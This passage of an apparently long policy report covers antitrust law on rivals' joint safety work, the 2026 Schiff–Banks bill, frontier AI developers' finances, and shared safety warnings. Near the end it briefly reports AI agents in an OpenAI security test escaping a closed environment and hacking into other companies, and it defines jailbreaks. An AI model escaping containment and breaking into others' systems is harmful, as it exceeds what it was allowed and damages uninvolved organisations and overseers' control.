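But Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, fourteen years after its merger with McDonnell Douglas, under pressure from Airbus, which was winning orders with a more efficient version of its A320. The merger had not eliminated that competition. The aviation regulator had also let Boeing employees do more of the certification work. And Boeing aircraft had serious faults before the 1997 merger, including a rudder problem that caused two 737 crashes in 1991 and 1994.

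A single company's history can't show what would have happened without the merger. Airbus is the obvious comparison, but it differs from Boeing in its ownership, its regulator and the age of its designs. Crash totals are also weak evidence, because flying became safer around the world after 1997 and crashes are too rare to reveal a gradual decline in safety at one manufacturer.

Boeing's internal records could provide a better test. If McDonnell Douglas's managers changed the culture, teams that came under their control early should have started overruling engineers or postponing inspections sooner than other teams. Until someone makes that comparison, it is reasonable to believe the merger contributed to the change in culture, but not that it caused the crashes by itself.

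### From established industries to new technologies

Lack of money is linked to worse safety more consistently than a change of owner is. The effects are usually modest, around 5% to 12% for a typical change in a company's finances, though the airlines Madsen studied are an exception. Mergers have improved safety, worsened it or had no detectable effect, depending partly on whether the buyer brought money and skill or debt and a savings target. A merger that rescues a struggling developer may therefore help safety even if it does nothing to end a race.

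Outside pressure also matters in several of these industries, whether it comes from patients who can go elsewhere, a costly shutdown or a regulator.

These numbers are hard to apply to developers of a new technology. Airlines and hospitals repeat similar work many times and have agreed definitions of an accident or a death in care. A developer may change its product every few months, before anyone has collected enough data to judge the last version. Its worst possible accident may also have little in common with the frequent, smaller harms measured in these studies.

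Profit margins are a poor measure of strain at a company that expects to lose money for years. The months of cash it has left, or the time until a promised launch, would be better measures. Cruise had plenty of money from GM when it hurried to expand, and BP could likewise have afforded a new valve.

The smaller airlines in Rose's study may be the closest match to developers of a new technology. Finances mattered most to safety at these airlines, possibly because regulators gave them more freedom to choose how much to spend on it, and developers often have even more freedom.

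## What competition law lets rivals do together on safety

Rivals that cooperate on safety also have to obey competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It restricts agreements between competitors, partly because companies can use joint technical work to avoid competing on safety. The US government accused American car makers of this in 1969, and the European Commission fined German car makers for it in 2021.

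### American car makers and smog

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. American car makers agreed in 1953 to research the problem together, and in 1955 they signed a licensing agreement through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. A federal judge described its terms in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973). The companies had to share their technical data on pollution controls, and none could publish its results or offer a new device to the public unless all the others agreed.

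Sharing results can by itself discourage research, as in the earlier model, and the veto also let the slowest company delay all the others. According to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, the other companies rebuked Ford when it promoted an exhaust device to the press in 1957.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. One of its examples was a simple connection that sends unburned gases from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back to the cylinders to burn. Experts attributed about a quarter of a car's pollution to the crankcase. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the connection cost buyers only $5 to $10.

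GM fitted the part to its 1961 models for California. Fifteen states alleged in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) that the companies then agreed not to fit it elsewhere until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing to. The industry made 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966, so even a one-year delay could leave millions of cars without the part.

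Competition from outside the car industry eventually forced car makers to move faster on exhaust controls. California law required the controls once the state had approved two devices, and in June 1964 the state approved four, all from companies outside the industry. According to the Justice Department, car makers had falsely said that exhaust controls were impossible for their 1966 models. In August 1964 they promised to have controls on those models, using their own methods.

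S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control in Los Angeles County, drew attention to the agreement in a 1964 speech. He asked what ten years of joint research had achieved, and suggested that it had mainly stopped any company from acting independently. The lawyer Ralph Nader told Griswold and the Justice Department that the arrangement might violate antitrust law. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, though its foreman said it would probably have brought charges if the department had asked.

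The car makers denied wrongdoing. The federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, and their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, said he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem. They settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission, so no court decided whether the delays had happened. Real later ruled that the licensing agreement was not illegal in itself. But a Justice Department memo that a congressman made public in 1971 had recommended criminal charges, which suggests at least some of the department's lawyers thought the evidence was strong.

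The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the settlement. It allowed the companies to keep sharing basic research, test methods and the results of tests on advanced prototypes. It barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls, restricting publicity about their research or exchanging confidential results from applied research.

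The settlement also barred the companies from jointly telling regulators whether they could meet a standard, unless the regulator authorised a joint statement in writing. If every company joins in a statement that a deadline is impossible, the regulator has no separate answer from a competitor to check it against.

### German car makers and diesel exhaust

Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) explains that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology at regular meetings. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills.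 They also exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption.

These decisions can limit how clean a car's exhaust is. If a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 km, for example, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 km, even if a second litre would remove more pollution. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but each could be confident that the others would not use it to win customers.

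Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen received a 45% reduction for its evidence and paid €502 million, while BMW paid €373 million. The Commission had also cut every fine by 20% because this was its first cartel case based only on technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

The European Commission objected to only some of what the companies had done together. Its competition department sent them a letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), listing eight kinds of joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further.

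| Joint work | Reason for not pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own models |
| Focusing joint development on liquid systems | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies |
| A standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could make one product for all these cars |
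| Warnings to refill the tank | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings |
| Planning a refill network | Companies needed one to sell the cars, provided they shared only anonymous, combined data |
| A common position on future laws | Companies could not use it to coordinate what they sold |

The letter gives the department's view, not a formal decision, but it fits the American settlement well. In both cases the companies could share knowledge and set minimum requirements, as long as each decided for itself how clean to make its cars. Companies can still exceed an agreed minimum level of safety, but an agreed maximum protects whichever of them would have done worst.

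### How American courts judge agreements

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. As Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Section 1 applies only if two or more companies have agreed on something. A company that decides alone to delay its product doesn't break the law, and neither do rivals that merely watch and imitate one another.

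Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, which means that a court will condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If two car makers built a shared crash-test track, for example, a court might ask whether it helped them develop better cars, and whether they had also used it to coordinate launch dates.

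The boundary between the two categories isn't fixed. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to limits on output when they have little experience with that kind of arrangement, or when the product couldn't exist without some agreement. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on rules before they can play one another.

Even under the rule of reason, companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing for work on price, arguing that engineers who did so would cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U.S* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978), the court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the law's central purpose, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

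The ruling still leaves room for safety measures that improve competition. A common crash test helps buyers compare cars, so a court can count that benefit. An agreement to sell no new cars until roads are safer might save many lives but would be hard to describe as good for competition.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and customers can all sue over illegal agreements. A customer who wins normally receives three times the actual loss. If an agreement cost ten million subscribers $20 each, they could claim $600 million instead of $200 million.

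Research ventures have some protection under competition law. A 1984 law, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the authorities also limits its members' liability to actual damages, $200 million in this example, and they may recover their legal costs if they win. The law covers joint testing and the exchange of research information. However, it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, so notifying the authorities would not protect an agreement to delay.

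The federal guidelines of 2000 also described "safety zones" for joint work that was unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

Several groups, including RAND, asked for guidance on AI security in response to the agencies' 2026 request for comments, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The agencies had not issued any by summer 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a letter about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

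### Four kinds of cooperation on AI

Some forms of cooperation between AI developers carry much greater legal risk than others. The table applies Felstead's analysis and the lessons of the two car cases to four of these forms.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about accidents, hazards and safety methods | Rule of reason | Including prices, customers or launch plans |
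| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason | Testing unreleased models, which can reveal a rival's plans |
| Setting common standards | Rule of reason | Agreeing not to exceed the standard, or using it to exclude a competitor |
| Agreeing to pause development | Possibly illegal *per se* | Binding promises and penalties |

An amendment to the research venture law applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop common standards. This could help the standards body that the leading AI developers are planning, provided the body sets minimum requirements and lets members compete to exceed them.

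An agreed pause is the hardest case because it resembles the alleged smog conspiracy, in which competitors decided together when to introduce a technology. The car makers allegedly held back a safety device, whereas AI developers would be holding back the product that creates the danger. That difference is important, but a court that treats a pause as a limit on output may never consider it.

One proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, starts with tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers receive a warning and stop work on similar models too. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

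The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to this plan:

- If each company decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. But a company has less reason to stop when its rivals may continue.
- If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering its purpose.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the plan is easier to defend. Even so, one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so it could still look like an agreement between competitors.
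- If a law orders companies to pause, they are obeying the law instead of conspiring, so the antitrust problem disappears.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the promises, warnings and checks that make a pause effective also help to prove that an agreement exists. In the earlier testing example, two firms could keep an agreement to test only if skipping the tests carried a large enough penalty. A contract with such a penalty would be useful evidence for anyone who sued them.

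OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival gets close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would almost certainly need the rival's consent to help. That consent could turn the promise into an agreement to limit output, although the charter is too vague to establish when the promise would apply.

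A court might be more lenient towards AI developers than it was towards the engineers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks this argument may have merit. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of years of litigation, and triple damages if the argument fails, so they may advise against a pause that a court would have allowed.

### The Schiff and Banks bill

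On 23 July 2026 senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some of this work from antitrust law. They were particularly concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

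The exemption reaches well beyond distillation. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with serious effects on security or public health.
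- People or authorities responsible for an AI system become much less able to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

This list leaves out many ordinary harms. For example, two companies that agreed to delay a chatbot because it might worsen teenagers' mental health would get no protection.

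The bill would let companies share information, software, staff and other help to deal with a covered risk. A company that receives help would need controls to keep its staff from using that help for other purposes. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department written notice describing the specific risk and the planned restriction.

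A company relying on the exemption would have to show that, more likely than not, it acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial" part of the conduct to have another purpose. The German car makers would have struggled to meet such a test, because smaller AdBlue tanks and longer gaps between refills had obvious commercial advantages.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case. It could also seek to stop one by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies meant well. A pause by three careful developers might increase those risks if it let a careless one take the lead.

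The bill's explicit ban on price fixing, boycotts and dividing markets applies only to sharing information and help. The sponsors may have left agreed delays out of the ban because an agreement to release a model only to trusted customers resembles a boycott of everyone else. Companies still couldn't agree to a delay mainly to raise prices, because that would fail the purpose test.

The bill's rules on notice have weaknesses. Companies would not have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. It also keeps the notices secret from the public. Griswold could question the smog agreement because its existence was public, but an outsider could not challenge a joint AI delay without knowing about it. Publishing a summary of each notice, without technical details that might help an attacker, would make abuse easier to detect.

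In late July, AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, listed no action beyond the bill's introduction in the Senate. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it did not pass before the new Congress met in January 2027. A similar exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks became law in December 2015, 20 months after the agencies issued guidance on such sharing.

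### Public statements and a survey of experts

Public statements about slowing down can also raise legal questions. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause its work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A company's conditional statement is weak evidence of an agreement with its competitors if the company is only giving its own view. It would become more suspicious if competitors replied that they accepted the condition. Anyone who sued would need to show that the companies had made a commitment to one another.

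In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on whether agreements to slow AI development for safety need special legal protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from antitrust agencies. The Chamber chose the experts, so their views don't necessarily represent the profession.

Opponents of an exemption had different reasons. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Another thought developers had shown they would not put safety first, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. A third worried that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and thought the agencies could change their guidance more easily.

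The experts also disagreed about the rule of reason. Some thought courts could already use it to distinguish real safety work from an excuse to avoid competing, but one argued that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If that expert is right, guidance could reassure companies that share test methods but could not make an agreed pause lawful.

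### How much legal fear matters

Some evidence suggests that antitrust law deters safety work. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation for AI developers. He testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. Researchers may also give up on a small project if they need a lawyer's approval before calling a colleague at another company.

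In 2014 the US antitrust agencies found that lawyers had warned some companies against sharing information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies publicly assured companies that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing, but companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing in 2015. Just Security suggests that this law may have done more to reassure companies than to change what they could legally do.

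However, many of the people making this argument want the law changed. The Just Security article was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Both the institute and Google support the bill. AI developers may also find it convenient to blame antitrust law when they don't want to help a competitor.

The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, yet the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year. This is rough evidence that legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle to cooperation, because if it were, developers should have cooperated less after the withdrawal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. Felstead thinks this may have been due to fear of regulators, but protecting trade secrets would be an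 equally good reason.

American car makers, drug companies and chip makers have shared safety research and standards under ordinary antitrust law, so that law is probably adequate for most of what AI developers want to do. Clear guidance and quicker business reviews would help with the doubtful cases, especially for small companies that can't afford much legal advice.

Guidance from federal agencies would not be enough to protect a binding pause, because customers and states could still sue. A pause would be much safer legally if Congress exempted it or a law required every developer to stop. An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe, where the treaty the Commission used against the German car makers expressly names limits on technical development as a restriction of competition.

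## Whether rising costs are pushing frontier AI developers together

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their costs are rising far faster than those of drug companies or chip makers, but by December 2026 no two of the leading developers had merged or formed a joint venture to build models. Competition law would make a merger difficult, but a more important reason is probably that investors, lenders and suppliers have so far given each company enough funding to continue alone.

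### What the leading developers spend

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues, estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive training runs would each cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Developers also pay for computing power to run experiments and answer customers' requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

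The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The revenue figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the losses from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describe the computing plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the funding rounds.

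| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in summer 2026, as an annual rate | Over $40 billion | About $65 billion |
| Operating loss in one recent quarter | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Yearly growth in computing costs | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| Future computing | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030 | $518 billion of commitments, mostly impossible to cancel |
| Private funding round, spring 2026 | $122 billion | $65 billion |

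Anthropic's reported revenue is higher than it would be under OpenAI's accounting. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and the business brought in more cash than it used. OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

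### Overrun or planned escalation

Developers planned most of the increase in costs. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Developers could see the trend years ahead, and they choose to train larger models to win customers, so these are what Sutton calls endogenous costs.

OpenAI has also had something like an overrun. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put its cash burn for the year roughly 80% above forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion. Cash burn is spending minus income, so weak sales raise it too. Spending accelerated sharply, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) also reported two months without revenue growth and a quarter running nearly 20% below internal projections.

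OpenAI's long-term computing plan grew by 43% between February and July, from about $600 billion to $856 billion. Stan cautions that the July figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. In any case, OpenAI chose to enlarge the plan, so the increase is not a cost overrun.

In the machine makers' example, two rivals needed a joint venture once the remaining cost exceeded what each could earn separately. AI developers have not clearly reached that point, because their revenue is growing along with their costs. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's finances suggest the market can support at least one developer at this level of spending, but OpenAI's losses make it less clear that the market can support two.

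### Suppliers that share the risk

AI developers do share their costs, but mostly with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new data centres. The largest part pays for Google's AI chips:

1. Lenders commit $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
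3. Anthropic's payments gradually repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the debt it doesn't back. Lenders of the unbacked debt are also repaid last, so the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's backing. Google backs the rent on the buildings in a similar way. Both companies profit when Anthropic uses more chips, so they have a reason to take the risk. In the ASML deal, by contrast, customers paid to help their supplier.

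Lenders arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing power soon. Companies have also raised money on the stock market. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina puts Anthropic's total above $100 billion. Companies that can raise this much have little need to share their research with competitors.

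### Mergers, hires and stakes

Developers have combined in other ways, as the table shows. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a smaller developer's technology and hires its founders and many of its staff, but the smaller company continues to exist.

| Deal | Form | Was cost a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Merger of two units of one company | Indirectly: Google wanted to pool staff and computing power to move faster |
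| xAI and SpaceX, 2026 | Merger of two companies that Elon Musk controlled | Partly: Musk expected data centres in space to provide cheaper computing |
| Inflection and Microsoft, 2024 | Licence and hire | No: Inflection announced a switch to business customers |
| Adept and Amazon, 2024 | Licence and hire | Yes: Adept wanted to stop raising money for its own large models |
| Character.AI and Google, 2024 | Licence and hire | Yes: an executive later said training had become too expensive |
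| Microsoft in OpenAI; Amazon and Google in Anthropic | Minority stakes | Yes: the developers needed money and computing power |

Neither merger in the table joined independent AI developers. Google Brain and DeepMind already had the same owner. DeepMind had spent years asking for more legal independence, partly so that an outside board could oversee its most powerful AI, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. The merged unit published a framework for severe risks in May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs in 2023 without merging, so the merger was probably not why the unit published its framework.

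Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) noted that the SpaceX merger gave xAI access to more capital. When the companies merged, several governments were already investigating xAI's chatbot, Grok, for generating sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. Soon after the deal, former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety. They were mostly describing the company before the merger, so their complaints don't show that SpaceX made the neglect worse, but nothing suggests that xAI put the extra money into safety first.

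The licence-and-hire deals come closest to the consolidation that rising costs should produce. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, yet within a year most of its staff had moved to Microsoft. All three smaller companies survived in name but stopped competing to build the most capable models. High costs have therefore driven out small developers without leading large ones to merge, which fits Sutton's theory of concentration better than the theory of joint ventures. You and Bye found that every other company that mainly develops models had annual revenue below $1 billion, so more of them may drop out.

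These deals could also remove the people who were supposed to keep a company's safety promises. In May 2024, two months after losing most of its team, Inflection joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks. The evaluation group METR compared 12 companies' plans in 2025, and Inflection's was not among them. Its absence may matter little, since Inflection no longer trained frontier models. Adept had not made the promise.

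Character.AI is a more worrying case because it lost its founders and much of its research team but kept its chatbot and millions of users, many of them teenagers. Families sued both Character.AI and Google over harm to children. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, more than a year after the deal. The staff losses didn't cause all of the harm, since some of it happened before the deal, but they left a smaller company to fix the product.

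Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two smaller developers, announced plans to merge in April 2026. They presented the deal mainly as a way to offer governments and companies an alternative to American suppliers. Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to match the leading models, so the merger had little effect on competition at the frontier.

### Investors and safety decisions

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and Microsoft became its main backer. Amazon and Google later invested in Anthropic without receiving board seats. Investors without board seats can share the cost of a model while leaving safety decisions to its developer.

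Microsoft and OpenAI shared one safety task, reviewing releases of OpenAI's most capable models through a joint board. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The test was small and caused no known harm, but it shows that a partner with its own product to launch may bypass a joint review.

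Investors can also influence developers in less direct ways. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. These companies could use this position to demand better safety evidence, much as Paccar got Aurora to put a human observer back in its trucks. They could equally push for faster releases, because they earn money when customers use the models.

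### Two approaches that failed

OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, shortly after dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, declined. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board refused. A leadership crisis prompted the first approach and Musk's long dispute with OpenAI led to the second, so neither was mainly about sharing costs.

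A merger would now be harder to arrange because the owners may disagree about what each company is worth, and so about how to divide the merged one. Dina reports that Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion and that OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two valuations should not be within 20% of each other.

### If the money runs short

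The companies backing AI developers are themselves borrowing heavily. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

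In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank expected large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and estimated their total debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion. If investors lost confidence in AI, developers and their backers could run short of money at the same time.

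OpenAI looks most exposed. It forecasts revenue of $105 billion and cash burn of $40 billion for 2027. If revenue fell 20% short and spending stayed the same, it would burn $61 billion. In December 2026 it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round, and it pays more to borrow because it has no credit rating.

A shortage of money would not necessarily make a developer stop. In the earlier inequality, *V* > *R* + *S*, the remaining cost *R* includes only what a company could avoid paying. Anthropic owes most of its $518 billion whether or not it trains models, so that bill gives it little reason to quit. It could rent out computing power it doesn't need. There is a market for this, and Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built. But if several developers tried this at once, rents would fall, which would lower *S*.

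A struggling developer would probably cut spending first, then sell a cloud company a larger stake or the whole business. A rival would be less likely to rescue it because the same shock would have hurt the rival too. American courts can allow a merger they would otherwise block if one of the companies is about to fail and has no other buyer, so a crisis might reduce the legal obstacle to rivals merging.

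Lower spending could slow the race among AI developers, but evidence from airlines and workplaces suggests that financial strain would also threaten safety budgets. A takeover, such as Aurora's acquisition of Uber's self-driving division, would probably preserve more safety work than a closure like Argo's.

### The case for a single project

Some people want leading developers to combine for safety reasons, whatever their finances. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to help a careful rival that is close to building highly capable AI, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this might apply.

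OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the condition, and no outsider can force it to decide. In June 2026 Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the race, but OpenAI planned to keep spending heavily to compete. The promise may still influence employees, who could ask why the company has not kept it.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a broader proposal, comparing a single project that would probably involve the US government closely with several competing ones. They reached different conclusions about race pressure, security and power.

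A single project would end the race between Western companies. But China could see the project as an attempt to dominate it and respond by speeding up its own work. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think the overall effect on racing is unclear.

The effect on security is also uncertain. Governments could concentrate on protecting one organisation, and thieves would have fewer places to steal from. But a single project might employ as many people and use as many suppliers as several smaller ones, and its models would be a more valuable target.

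Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Its leaders, or the officials controlling it, would have AI that nobody else in the West could match, and no competing developer could expose abuses or offer an alternative. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be a bad idea, and they would rather improve the governance of whichever arrangement emerges.

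The danger of concentrated power is a strong objection to a merger because the people who control the most capable AI may be able to prevent anyone from reversing it. The benefits are less certain, and companies may achieve some of them without merging by reducing hostility, for example by testing each other's models. The case for a single project would be stronger if such cooperation failed and the leading developers were visibly cutting back on safety to keep up with each other.

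### Developers outside any merger

A Western merger would not bind Chinese companies or developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general capabilities (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If those gaps stayed the same, a merged project that stopped for a year would lose its lead well before it restarted.

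The gaps might grow, though. Some outside developers rely on distillation, so they would progress more slowly if the leading models stopped improving. China's six leading AI companies also have less money to spend, with about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. But they have stayed within months of the leaders, which suggests that lack of money alone won't hold them back for long.

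A merged project could use its lead to find dangers early and warn everyone else. It could do little about a dangerous model whose weights were already public, because the developer can't take back copies people have made.

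## Shared safety work among frontier AI developers

The leading AI developers have stayed separate, but they have begun to share some safety work. They exchange warnings about threats, and two of them have tested each other's models. In 2026 they started planning common standards and discussing whether to slow down together. Each company still decides for itself when to release a model.

### Warnings about flaws and threats

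Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about three kinds of danger:

- Flaws in a model's safeguards, such as a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden.
- Threats from outsiders, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it.
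- New abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

Developers train their models in similar ways, and the same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. A company that finds a hazard can therefore help protect the others, but only if it tells them.

Outsiders can't tell whether members send many warnings or few. The forum has good reason to keep a warning confidential until the flaw is fixed, but it could publish a yearly count and say how many warnings led a member to change a model. The drug companies in eTOX at least counted the studies they shared. Chris Meserole testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation, which is one gap in their shared work.

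In 2023, the forum also announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, with money from members and philanthropists. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic alone spends that much on computing in a little over two hours.

Some of the most useful warnings have been public, so they also reach developers outside the forum. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its security tests had escaped a closed environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One of them was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

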